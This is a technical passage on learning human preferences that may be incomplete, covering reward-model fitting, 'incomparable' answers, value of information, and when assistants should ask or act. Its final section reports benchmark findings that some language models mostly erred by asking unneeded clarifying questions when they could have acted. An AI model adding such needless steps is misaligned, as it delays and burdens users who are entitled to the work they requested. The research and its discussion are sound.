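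The pattern also appears in real choices. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, in an experiment described by He and Natenzon, adjusted two lotteries for each of 21 students until the student chose them about equally often. A third lottery was better than one of the two in every respect. The students chose it over that lottery 95% of the time, but over the other only 78% of the time.

These frequencies show that something besides a small difference in utility makes people inconsistent about certain pairs. A preference gap would explain this, but so would other things.

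### The same pattern without a gap

Suppose Ana has a complete ranking at every moment, but her taste drifts. After a bad night's sleep she cares more about quiet, and after a long train delay she cares more about the commute. If her w varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, she will produce the same three frequencies as before. The frequencies would also match for any other list of pairs, because in both cases we predict her choice by drawing a w and taking the flat with the higher utility. The cases differ in whether w describes what she prefers at that moment or only how she gets herself to answer.

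Asking several questions in quick succession would help a little. If Ana's taste changes only overnight, she will never choose A over B and then B over A+ on the same morning, since the first choice requires w above 0.5 and the second requires w below 0.46. If she draws a new weight for every answer, she will do this about 20% of the time. But a person with a gap might also keep one weight all morning, perhaps to avoid looking inconsistent, and a person's taste might change within minutes, so the learner can mostly infer from the timing of reversals how long a weight lasts.

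The pattern can appear even when every question has a correct answer. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo, also described by He and Natenzon, prison inmates in Michigan saw rectangles in pairs and judged which had the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates picked each half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. They picked it correctly 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Areas form a complete ranking, so the inconsistency came from the difficulty of judging them. Someone who finds it hard to judge how much a long commute will bother her could also have a complete ranking and still choose inconsistently.

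### Why more answers make the learner more confident

If no reward function fits Ana's choices, one might expect the learner to notice as the data accumulate. A learner that only estimates rewards will not. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a formula that shows why. Let p be the true frequency of a choice and q the frequency that a reward function predicts. Under the usual training objective, the extra loss from using that reward function is the average over questions of

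D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With enough data, the learner settles on the reward function that makes the average smallest. Such a function exists whether or not the person has a ranking.

If the learner asks Ana all three questions equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit is as follows.

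| Choice | Ana's frequency | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 35% |
| A+ over B | 60% | 75% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 85% |

To fit the large difference between A+ and A, the learner places A+ above B and A below B. It concludes that B is better than A by 0.62 units of reward, even though Ana chooses each of them half the time. If the learner is also given that her utility is a weighted average and estimates the noise level from her answers, it gets w = 0.485.

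The standard error of that 0.62 is about 0.18 after 100 answers to each question and about 0.018 after 10,000. By then the learner is practically certain that B is better than A. But the standard error measures only how precisely the data determine the best-fitting reward function, not how well that function fits. The average divergence stays at about 0.09 per answer however many answers the learner collects.

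The result also depends on which questions the learner asks. If it asks about A+ and A a tenth as often as the other pairs, the best fit gives A a 47% chance against B and gives A+ only a 67% chance against A. A correct model of Ana would converge to the same rewards under either mix of questions. A learner could check its model by refitting with different mixes, or by comparing predicted frequencies with observed ones. A failed check would show that the model is wrong, but the drifting taste and the rectangles would also make it fail.

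### Learners that choose their own questions

A learner that picks informative questions may ask about gaps more than anything else. Suppose the assistant assumes Ana is in case one and has narrowed w to between 0.3 and 0.7. To narrow it further, it must ask about a pair of flats that some of the remaining weights rank one way and others the opposite way. If Ana is in case two, those pairs are exactly her gaps, so every further question that looks useful to the assistant is about a pair she has no preference between.

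Suppose also that the assistant takes each answer at face value. It asks about A and B, Ana takes A, and the range shrinks to 0.5–0.7. It then finds a pair that splits this range at 0.6, and whatever Ana says, the range halves again. After seven questions it is about 0.003 wide. Ana's answers can never contradict each other, because the assistant doesn't ask about weights it has already ruled out. The process looks like successful learning, but if the assistant started again the next day, Ana's first answer would have an even chance of sending it into the other half of the original range.

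Allowing for noise helps only partly. A learner that chooses questions whose two answers it predicts to be about equally likely will keep returning to A and B as long as Ana's answers stay evenly split. A learner that maximizes information gain will eventually stop, because it infers that the flats are equally good and that she is choosing at random. But it may never ask her to choose between A and A+, which would reveal its mistake. Under the weighted-average formula, A+ is worth 0.5 more than A at every w, so if the noise level is fixed in advance, her choice between them carries no information about w. A learner with the standard noise level would predict that she takes A+ 62% of the time, and its objective would give it no reason to test that prediction.

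### What richer reward models can and cannot fix

Reward models for language models usually learn from many annotators, who compare or rate responses. Such a model turns each response into a list of features and computes a score from them. Dong and colleagues show that adding features reduces only one part of the model's prediction error.

Let p̄ be the share of annotators' choices that go to one response over another. Let p̃ be the same share averaged over all the pairs that look identical to the model given its features, and let q be the share that the reward function predicts. The excess loss splits exactly into two terms:

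excess loss = average of D(p̄‖p̃) + average of D(p̃‖q)

The first term, the embedding loss, is the information the model loses by treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, is the error from forcing the remaining judgements onto a single scale. Adding features reduces the embedding loss but also reveals more conflicting comparisons.

In one example, annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1, each by two to one. Any reward function that ranks 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 must rank 1 above 3, so none fits these preferences. A model with a single feature that is the same for responses 1 and 3 can distinguish only two kinds of response. The two kinds win equally often against each other, and a constant reward fits those results perfectly, so all of the loss, about 0.057 per comparison, is embedding loss. With a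 second feature, the model can distinguish all three responses, and the embedding loss disappears. The best reward is still constant, so the same 0.057 is now agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that never falls as features are added. They also measured the agreement cost and the embedding loss on synthetic data and on three real datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the features became richer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of richness. However, a model can always ignore an extra feature, so if each set of features includes the previous one, the lowest achievable total cannot rise. Any increase in the measured total must then come from something else, such as incomplete fitting.

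Poor features can also hide the evidence of a gap. A learner that could not distinguish A+ from A would treat them as one kind of flat, which Ana chooses over B about 55% of the time. It would detect no conflict and would probably infer a slight preference. Better features would reveal the conflict but not the reason for it. In the analysis by Dong and colleagues, every annotator has a complete utility function, and the agreement cost comes entirely from differences between people.

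### Disagreement that looks like a gap

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. Participants took KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If these were one person's frequencies, they would violate strong transitivity, which requires at least 84% for the last pair. We might conclude that this person finds chocolate and fruit hard to compare. But the following group would produce the same figures:

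| Share of people | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Everyone in this group has a complete ranking and follows it every time. Similarly, a hundred tenants whose fixed weights were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 would together produce Ana's 50%, 60% and 100%, though none of them would have a gap in their preferences.

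Disagreement between people cannot explain every pattern of choices. Suppose x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 90% of the time, and x beats z 60% of the time. If everyone has a fixed ranking, at most 10% of people put y above x and at most 10% put z above y, so at least 80% must put x above z. Si shows that the pattern is impossible even if people make mistakes, as long as each person's choices fit a single scale. It is also impossible for a person who draws a weight from the same distribution for each answer and follows the resulting ranking. A learner that found these frequencies could rule out both explanations, and would have to consider that some pairs are harder to compare than others.

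Si turned this reasoning into a statistical test and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment on how similar images look. In both, differences between people explained the violations better than differences in difficulty, accounting for more of the real data while ruling out more randomly generated data. The pooled figures gave no reason to suspect gaps in the participants' preferences, but the participants may still have had some. To find a gap within one person, a researcher needs repeated answers from that person, and most datasets contain few of these.

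### When the question creates the preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated answers in two datasets of human ratings of AI prompts and responses. In one, PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same annotator had rated two nearly identical items. In 136 of these, about 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

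They then examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where a person gives an answer without having an opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, which a person puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which the annotator noticed. These proportions don't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they describe only cases that were already inconsistent and the classification relies on judgements about what a person could reasonably have an opinion on.

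Constructed preferences resemble the random-weight model because several considerations are relevant and their weights vary between occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks an option in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. But they object that the same 75% could come from a person with no opinion, or from the wording or order of the questions, and that a standard model of noisy choice does not distinguish these cases. Inattention could also cause inconsistent choices, but they report that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

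The errors also need not cancel out. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It is not yet known whether removing them would lead to better reward models.

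So far Ana has gone back to her full range of weights after every answer, but a choice might also change which weights she considers fair. Suppose she has to pick between A and B, picks A, and from then on considers only weights above 0.5 fair. She will now always choose A over B, and A+ over B. Her answers are consistent, so the learner concludes that she prefers A, which is true now but wasn't before she chose. Had she drawn a weight below 0.5, she might have become just as firm in preferring B.

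Ghafouri and colleagues treat stable answers over time as one mark of a genuine preference, but a preference that began with the first question would also produce stable answers. If many people like Ana answered the same question, about half would settle on each flat, and they would look like two groups who had always wanted different things. To tell the difference, a researcher could randomly vary the first question and check whether people's later preferences depended on it.

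## What can be learned when "I cannot compare these" is a permitted answer

If Ana could say that she cannot compare flats A and B, the assistant would not have to guess what a forced pick meant. Drago and colleagues study what a learner can recover from such answers in comparison-based reinforcement learning. In their setting, a person who compares two trajectories may answer that they are equivalent or incomparable instead of picking one. The learner uses these answers as data, whereas developers who use ordinary comparisons commonly throw away the pairs that a person declines to rank.

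### A model with four answers

The person has several utility functions, one for each objective, and the answer depends on how far apart the two options are on each. Let δ₁, …, δ_d be these differences for d objectives, where a positive number means that the first option is ahead. Drago and colleagues set conditions on which answer should be the most likely:

- a preference, when one option is far ahead on every objective
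- "equivalent", when all the differences are close to zero
- "incomparable", when one option is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the others

Their model gives each answer a score.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| The second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| Equivalent | α |
| Incomparable | γ√((δ₁ − δ̄)² + … + (δ_d − δ̄)²) + β |

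The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. δ̄ is the average difference, so the square root is zero when the first option is ahead by the same amount on every objective, and it grows as the differences become more unequal. γ controls how strongly this variation leads to the answer "incomparable", while α and β describe the person's general tendency to answer "equivalent" or "incomparable". With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

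Suppose Ana's two objectives are quiet and commute, with γ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and β = 0. The differences between A and B are 6 and −6. Both preference scores are then 0, "equivalent" scores 0.1, and "incomparable" scores 0.5 × √72, or about 4.24.

| Flats | First is better | Second is better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | 1% | 2% | 96% |
| A+ and B | 2% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
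| A and an identical flat | 24% | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| A+ and A | 38% | 14% | 25% | 23% |

Sweetening A hardly affects its comparison with B, because it adds 0.5 to both differences and the conflict between them stays the same. Where there is no conflict, the same improvement has a larger effect, raising the chance that Ana prefers the first flat from 24% to 38%.

The last row also shows how noisy the answers are for similar options. A+ is better than A on both scores, but Ana still calls them incomparable 23% of the time, so one such answer is weak evidence of a gap. For flats with scores (8, 8) and (2, 2), she prefers the first more than 99% of the time.

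Drago and colleagues also want a person to report a preference more often than incomparability whenever one option is at least as good on every objective and better on some. This limits γ. If one flat is quieter by 4 and the commutes are the same, the preference scores 2 and the conflict term is 2.83γ, so with γ = 1 Ana would most often call the flats incomparable. This happens because the formula measures how much the differences vary in size, not whether they have opposite signs. With two objectives, γ must stay below about 0.71. With three, it must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61, and with four or more, no value meets all the conditions.

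### Why fitting the model is hard

The learner fits the model by searching for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing a loss. This is easy when the loss is convex, because a learner that keeps reducing the loss will then reach its minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the conditions on the most likely answers has a convex loss.

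The answer "incomparable" does not reveal which objective favours which flat. Flat A might be quieter and flat B have the better commute, or the reverse, and both explanations fit the answer equally well. The loss is therefore not convex, because convexity would require an explanation halfway between these two to fit at least as well as they do. At that halfway point the flats are equal on both objectives, so the model predicts "equivalent" instead of "incomparable".

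The general proof follows a line of comparisons in which the first option is ahead by x on one objective and behind by x on the other. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability is above 1/4 and its loss stays finite. The loss is convex, and a convex function with finite limits at both ends of a line is constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability p everywhere on the line. At x = 0, "equivalent" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2. Towards the ends, "equivalent" must become less likely than "incomparable", and convexity allows this only if the probability of "equivalent" falls to zero. The two preference answers then share the remaining 1 − p, and since neither can exceed p, both keep a positive probability. By the same argument, their probabilities must be constant too. That leaves no probability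 for "equivalent" at x = 0, where it should be the most likely answer.

Drago and colleagues assume that each utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as the two scores of a flat. They prove that if the learner finds the best fit, the divergence between the true and learned probabilities of the answers shrinks at least as fast as about 1/√N, where N is the number of answers. With a hundred times as many answers, the bound is about ten times smaller.

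If the learner gets stuck at a local optimum, a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall, the upper bound on its error has a second term. This term is proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, and more data do not reduce it. A particular local optimum may do much better than the bound. Still, a learner that asks mostly about conflicting pairs, as in the previous section, gets a weaker guarantee.

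With two objectives, the learner can avoid the problem by guessing, for each "incomparable" answer, which objective favours the first option more. The loss is convex for any fixed combination of guesses, so the learner can solve each case separately and keep the best solution. In most combinations, the guesses contradict each other, and these can be ruled out. For flats with two scores, 100 "incomparable" answers give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations but leave at most 100 cases to solve. However, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of features, and Drago and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for three objectives.

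### What the answers reveal about the objectives

Even unlimited answers and a perfect fit leave some of the objectives undetermined. The scores depend only on the sum of the differences and on γ times their spread, so any two sets of objectives that agree on both produce the same answers. Drago and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity if the comparisons are varied enough. The comparisons must include a pair whose differences are a scaled-up version of another pair's. Doubling all the differences doubles the conflict term but does not change β, so the learner can separate Ana's conflict from a general habit of answering "incomparable".

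The learner can therefore recover the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, it can also recover the conflict between them, but not the conflict's scale or which objective is which.

Because the scale is unknown, the learner can find the midpoint of Ana's range of weights but not its width. So far in this section, her objectives have been the raw scores, which is the same as considering every weight from 0 to 1 fair. Suppose instead that they are her utilities at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, as in case two. The sum is still quiet plus commute, but the difference between the two utilities is only 0.4 times the difference between the raw scores. If γ is 1.25 instead of 0.5, every answer has the same probability as before.

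These two descriptions of Ana differ on the comparison between A and the flat with scores (3, 4), but under both, she calls the pair incomparable about 67% of the time and prefers A about 25% of the time.

| Ana's range | γ | A and B | A and the flat with scores (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | gap | gap |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.25 | gap | she prefers A |

The gap between A and B does not depend on the width. Their totals are equal and Ana's answers show a conflict, so every set of objectives that fits her answers has one objective that favours A and another that favours B. A learner can therefore detect a gap without being able to tell how far it extends. In that case, Ana's preferences are both incomplete and partially identifiable.

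The data show that when the differences are large, she mostly answers "incomparable" until one flat's advantage is about 5.8 times the other's. If her range is 0.3 to 0.7, she has a preference as soon as the ratio passes 7/3, so she often answers "incomparable" when she prefers one of the flats. If her range is 0 to 1, she never prefers a flat that is worse on either score, so she reports preferences she does not have.

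Requiring γ to be below 0.71 would rule out the narrower range. The range would then have to run at least from about 0.15 to 0.85, and A and the flat with scores (3, 4) would be a gap. But this requirement assumes which of Ana's answers are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner cannot get this kind of normative assumption from observation.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers, even when the learner knows γ. Suppose Ana also cares about light, and one flat is ahead of another by 7 on quiet, 1 on commute and 1 on light. The average difference is 3. Replacing each difference with twice the average minus the original gives −1, 5 and 5, which have the same sum and spread. Doing this for every pair of flats gives a new set of objectives that produces the same answers. The first flat is better on every objective in the original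 set, so Ana prefers it, but it is worse on one objective in the new set, so she has a gap in her preferences.

Drago and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated expert on a 5-by-5 grid. The expert's objectives were to reach a target cell and to reach the top row, and a second version added avoiding obstacles. From 5,000 comparisons, the learner closely recovered the first two objectives, up to a constant. With all three, it assigned part of the obstacle penalty to the other objectives. The expert followed the model exactly and the learner was given the true γ, so the example illustrates the theorem but does not test whether people answer this way.

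Despite the ambiguity, the learner always finds the option with the highest total. With two objectives, if it sets γ at least as high as the true value, any option that is best under some weighting of the learned objectives is also best under some weighting of the true ones, but it may miss others. For example, if Ana's range is 0 to 1 and the learner assumes γ = 1.25, it will consider only weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and could overlook a very quiet flat that is best at w = 0.9. With three objectives, it may propose an option that is worse than another on every true objective, though the gap on at least one of them is at most a quarter of the widest objective's range.

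The learner also has to know how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues consider this reasonable because a designer knows which criteria the system should balance, such as speed and safety in driving. But Ana might hesitate over something the designer left out, such as how far each flat is from her sister's. A learner could try several numbers of objectives and check which one best predicts answers it has not seen. Finding the smallest number of utility functions that represents a given partial ranking is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

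### What the label may hide

The model attributes every "incomparable" answer either to conflict or to a constant habit. Other causes can look like conflict:

- **Missing facts.** If Ana cannot settle how likely the empty shop is to become a bar, the learner will treat this gap in her beliefs as a conflict between objectives.
- **An ambiguous question.** "Better" could mean better for the coming year or better for the next ten. Each reading has its own utility function, and Ana may decline to choose because she does not know which one the assistant means.
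- **Reluctance.** If Ana is equally reluctant to answer all questions, β accounts for it. If she avoids questions with a lot at stake, she may answer "incomparable" more often as the differences grow, as she would if her objectives conflicted.

The right response depends on the cause. More facts or a clearer question would not help with a conflict between quiet and commute.

Another cause is poor discernment. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives a model in which a person has a single utility function but keeps both options whenever their utilities differ by no more than a threshold. Making the differences between the options larger can reveal this. If Ana has a single weight of 0.475 and cannot notice utility differences of 0.4 or less, she keeps both A and B. But flats with scores (10, 0) and (0, 10) differ in utility by 0.5, so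 she prefers the second. In case two she would still have no preference, since the first is ahead by 4 at w = 0.7 and behind by 4 at w = 0.3.

Wang doubts that an "incomparable" option would work in large surveys. People would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work, and relying on a few trained experts would make the data less representative. This is a serious objection to assuming that people who choose "incomparable" have made that distinction correctly. A learner could instead let people decline to choose, then use sweetened or stretched pairs to find out why they declined.

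Benavoli and colleagues come close to permitting "I cannot compare these" by letting a person keep both options without giving a reason. In their simulation, the person rejects an option only if another beats it on both of two hidden utility functions. From 100 choices, the learner recovered both functions up to increasing transformations, which preserve the order of the options but not the size of the differences. They fixed the number of utility functions at two and assumed that no two options ever have equal utility, so keeping both always meant that the two functions ranked them differently. With real people, the learner would also have to allow for ties.

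They have a further reason to permit this answer. In their model, an assistant can act at once, do nothing or defer to the person. If a rational person can report that two options are incomparable, neither acting at once nor doing nothing is ever better on all of the person's utility functions than deferring. When the person also makes mistakes, whether this holds depends on the case.

### Can an optimizing agent recognize a hard choice?

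An assistant acting for Ana may need to recognize a gap in her preferences without asking her each time. Wang calls this the Identification Problem and argues that current agents that pursue several objectives cannot solve it.

Some agents with several objectives combine them into a single total. For example, a self-driving car's planner may score each path on safety, comfort and progress, then choose the path with the best weighted total, using weights that engineers set by testing. Given any two totals, either one is better or they are equal, so this kind of agent can prefer one option or treat the two as tied, but it can never find them incomparable.

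Other agents use Pareto optimization, which removes an option if another is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. In a study of liver transplants that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, plotted the best available trade-offs between deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left the choice to policymakers. A person may prefer one of the remaining options to another, be indifferent between them, or be unable to compare them. A and the flat with scores (3, 4) would both remain, although Ana in case two prefers A. A and B would also both remain, whether she was indifferent between them or could not compare them.

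Measuring the agent's indecision does not help either. An agent that gives two actions equal probability may be uncertain, consider them equally good, or face a hard choice. A language model can describe a choice as hard, but Wang regards this as predicting what people would say rather than weighing the options.

Wang thinks this matters because experts could agree completely on which values are relevant and still agree that no single set of weights is correct. An agent with one set of weights would then be misaligned with the experts even though it had nothing left to learn about their values.

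Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently, each in a way a reasonable person could accept. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard, and the agent could pick arbitrarily or hand the choice to a person, though a self-driving car in traffic rarely has time for that.

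Wang has not tested the ensemble, but its logic is sound. It is the multi-utility rule from case two, and also Pareto comparison with acceptable weightings in place of the raw objectives. So the obstacle is which functions the agent compares, not optimization over several objectives itself.

Finding the right models is harder. An ensemble's members may also disagree because they have learned from too little data, which would be ignorance rather than a gap. Wang stresses this difference when comparing the proposal with robust optimization, which assumes that one correct set of weights exists but is unknown. If the designers fit the ensemble to Ana's four kinds of answer, Drago and colleagues' result also applies. An ensemble that spans weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and one that spans 0 to 1 can fit her answers equally well, but only the second would treat A and the flat with scores (3, 4) as a hard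 choice.

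## Why the value of asking can fall to zero

An assistant can stop asking Ana about a gap in her preferences without recognizing that the gap exists. It can compare what it would gain from her answer with the burden of asking her, and book a flat when the gain is too small. The gain can be exactly zero because she has no preference to report, but it can also be zero for several other reasons, and in most of those cases her preference is definite.

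### What an answer is worth

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define the expected value of information for a system that recommends items to a user. The system works out the expected utility of its best recommendation after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the expected utility of its best recommendation now:

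EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × max E[u(x) | r] − max E[u(x)]

The sum is over the answers r that the user might give to question q, and each maximum is over the options x.

Suppose Ana is in case one and answers without mistakes. The assistant has to book A or B, and it considers every w from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely. The average w is 0.5, so each flat has an expected utility of 5. If the assistant asks which flat she prefers and she says A, w must be above 0.5, so its average rises to 0.6 and A's expected utility rises to 5.6. If she says B, the average falls to 0.4 and B's expected utility rises to 5.6. Either answer raises the expected utility of the booking from 5 to 5.6, so the question is worth 0.6. Asking it again is worth nothing, because she would give the same answer and the assistant would book the same flat.

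A short argument shows that the value is never negative, and when it is zero. Let x* be a best decision before asking. If the assistant stuck to x* whatever Ana said, its expected utility, averaged over her answers, would be the same as it is now. We can therefore rewrite the formula as

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × (max E[u(x) | r] − E[u(x*) | r])

None of the brackets can be negative, because the best decision after an answer is at least as good as x*. The sum is zero exactly when every bracket is zero, which means x* is still a best decision after every answer that could occur. De Lara and Gossner prove a general version of this in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019). They also show that if several decisions tie for best beforehand, the sum is zero only if all of them stay best after every possible answer.

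*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) derives the same inequality from the convex shape of the best achievable utility. If m is the assistant's average estimate of w, its best booking is worth the larger of 2 + 6m and 8 − 6m, which graphs as a V with its lowest point at m = 0.5. An answer moves m up or down by amounts that average to zero. If m stays on one arm of the V, the gains and losses cancel, but from the lowest point a move in either direction is a gain. A hint that moved m from 0.5 to either 0.49 or 0.51 would be worth 0.06, while an equally small hint at m = 0.6 would be worth nothing.

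De Lara and Gossner find more generally that information is most valuable when it breaks a tie. So if the assistant's estimates for two flats are equal and asking is still worth nothing, no available answer could make it favour either flat, even slightly. This would be true if the assistant knew that w was exactly 0.5, in which case Ana would be indifferent and have no gap in her preferences.

### Worthless questions about definite preferences

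Once Ana has said A, the assistant knows that w is between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose it now asks her to compare A with a flat that scores (6, 5), which someone else has already rented. She prefers A exactly when w is above 0.6, so her answer would halve the remaining range. That full bit of information would be worth nothing, because A beats B throughout the range. Vendrov and colleagues make this criticism of methods that choose questions by information gain, since often only a small part of the information affects the recommendation.

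If the flat with scores (6, 5) came back on the market, the same answer would be worth 0.125, even though nothing about Ana would have changed.

The value of asking can also be zero when the assistant has a limited choice of questions. Suppose w could again be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, but the assistant can ask Ana only whether she prefers A or the flat with scores (3, 4). She would prefer A at every w in the range, so the question is worth nothing, although learning w itself would be worth 0.6.

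Partial identifiability can reduce the value of asking to zero in this way. In the earlier example, a person takes a safe action worth 7 over a risky one that leads to state X or state Y with equal chance. When the chance of X rises to 0.9, the risky action is worth 9 under one reward function that fits this behaviour and 5 under another. If the learner considers both equally likely, knowing the right one would be worth 1 at the new odds. But both predict the same behaviour at even odds, so any number of further observations at those odds would be worth nothing, even though the person has a clear preference that the learner needs to know.

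An assistant that can choose its questions freely can avoid some of these zeros. Vendrov and colleagues use Viappiani and Boutilier's result that, when people answer reliably, replacing a question's options with those the system would recommend after each answer never lowers the question's value. For example, suppose the assistant must book A or B. Asking Ana to compare A with a flat that scores (7, 2.5) separates weights above 1/3 from those below, and is worth about 0.18. The assistant would book A after one answer and B after the other, so the replacement question compares A and B directly, which is worth 0.6.

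Finally, asking adds nothing if the assistant will get the information anyway. If Ana would lose nothing by swapping flats later, the assistant can book A and let her correct the choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in REVOIR, a method that helps language-model assistants decide whether to ask a question or act. In one test with a small model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, while every other method in the comparison asked more.

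### When one more answer is worthless but two are not

Most practical calculations consider only the next question, which can also make the value of asking zero. Suppose Ana answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, with independent mistakes, and the assistant can ask only about A and B. The mistakes reduce the value of her first answer from 0.6 to about 0.38. Say she picks A. If she then picked B, the two answers would cancel out and the flats would be tied again. A would still be a best booking whichever she picked, so her second answer is worth zero. But her second and third answers together are worth about 0.10, because two Bs in a row would change the booking.

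Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, describe the same problem in medical diagnosis. Sometimes no single test is worth its cost, even though a pair of tests would be. Checking every sequence of tests takes too long, so they rank the tests by value minus cost and evaluate the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, their method recommends the first test in the ranking. For large groups, they approximate the combined evidence with a normal distribution, which keeps the calculation manageable.

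It is less clear how often the shortcut matters. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a system for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce accuracy. Even so, a zero from a one-step calculation is weaker evidence than a zero for every sequence of questions.

### When to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule is to keep asking as long as some question's value exceeds the burden of answering it. An assistant that follows this rule may stop asking even when the value of asking is positive. If a question places a burden of 0.7 on Ana, the assistant will not ask her about A and B, although her answer would be worth 0.6.

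Other rules use information instead of utility. *Asking Easy Questions* shows that a robot that chooses questions by information gain should stop exactly when the best question's gain, minus its cost, is negative. If costs stay the same, the robot only needs to look one question ahead, because the information gained from a question tends to shrink as other answers accumulate. The expected value of information does not always shrink this way, as Ana's second and third answers showed. But a robot that follows the information rule can ask for too long. With w between 0.5 and 0.7, it would keep asking about w as long as the information gain exceeded the cost, even though the answers could not change the booking.

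*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the information rule on simulated users in four tasks. In all four, the rule stopped asking questions when total information minus cost was nearly optimal, but this total does not measure how much the information improved the robot's decisions.

In practice, estimated values rarely reach zero. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) covers language models that ask questions to guess an object or diagnose a patient. It says the next question is highly unlikely to provide exactly zero information, so its method stops at a threshold instead. A system may therefore have stopped asking only because the next answer would probably add little.

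REVOIR estimates utility directly. It keeps a small set of guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers each guess would lead to, and asks only if the expected reward after an answer, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the reward from acting now. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on household tasks such as making breakfast for a user who avoids dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

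Those users were simulated too, and each had a fixed intent for the assistant to discover. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead. It may stop asking because of the penalty for asking, the chance of a later correction or the limits of the estimate. The method does not represent users who have no preference.

### Language models that ask when they could act

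An assistant can also decide whether to ask without using probabilities. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* by Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gives a rule for this. The assistant should act if some option is acceptable under every preference that fits what it knows. If each of those preferences has an acceptable option but no single option is acceptable under all of them, it should ask. If no option meets the request, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

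When "acceptable" means "best", the choice between acting and asking depends on whether perfect information about preferences would have any value. It has none if one option is best under every possible preference, because that option stays best whatever the assistant learns. If no such option exists and every possible preference has a positive probability, perfect information has a positive value.

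Li and colleagues gave language models 4,320 tasks about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups of people. They paired each task where the model should act with a similar one where it should ask or propose a change. In the preference tasks, they hid one comparison from an otherwise complete ranking.

GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks and got both tasks in a pair right 85.6% of the time. It made 303 of its 321 errors in tasks where it should have acted, erring in about 14% of those tasks and under 1% of the others. Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should have acted.

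The wording of the instructions also mattered. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues specified the required answer in more detail and asked for supporting evidence. The share of pairs that GPT-6-Astra got right rose from 85.7% to 95.2%, and Claude-5-Sonnet's rose from 74.1% to 88.7%. A question from a language model is therefore weak evidence that the answer matters. Not asking isn't reliable evidence that the answer doesn't matter, either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as they spent more effort on reasoning, but their answers didn't consistently improve.

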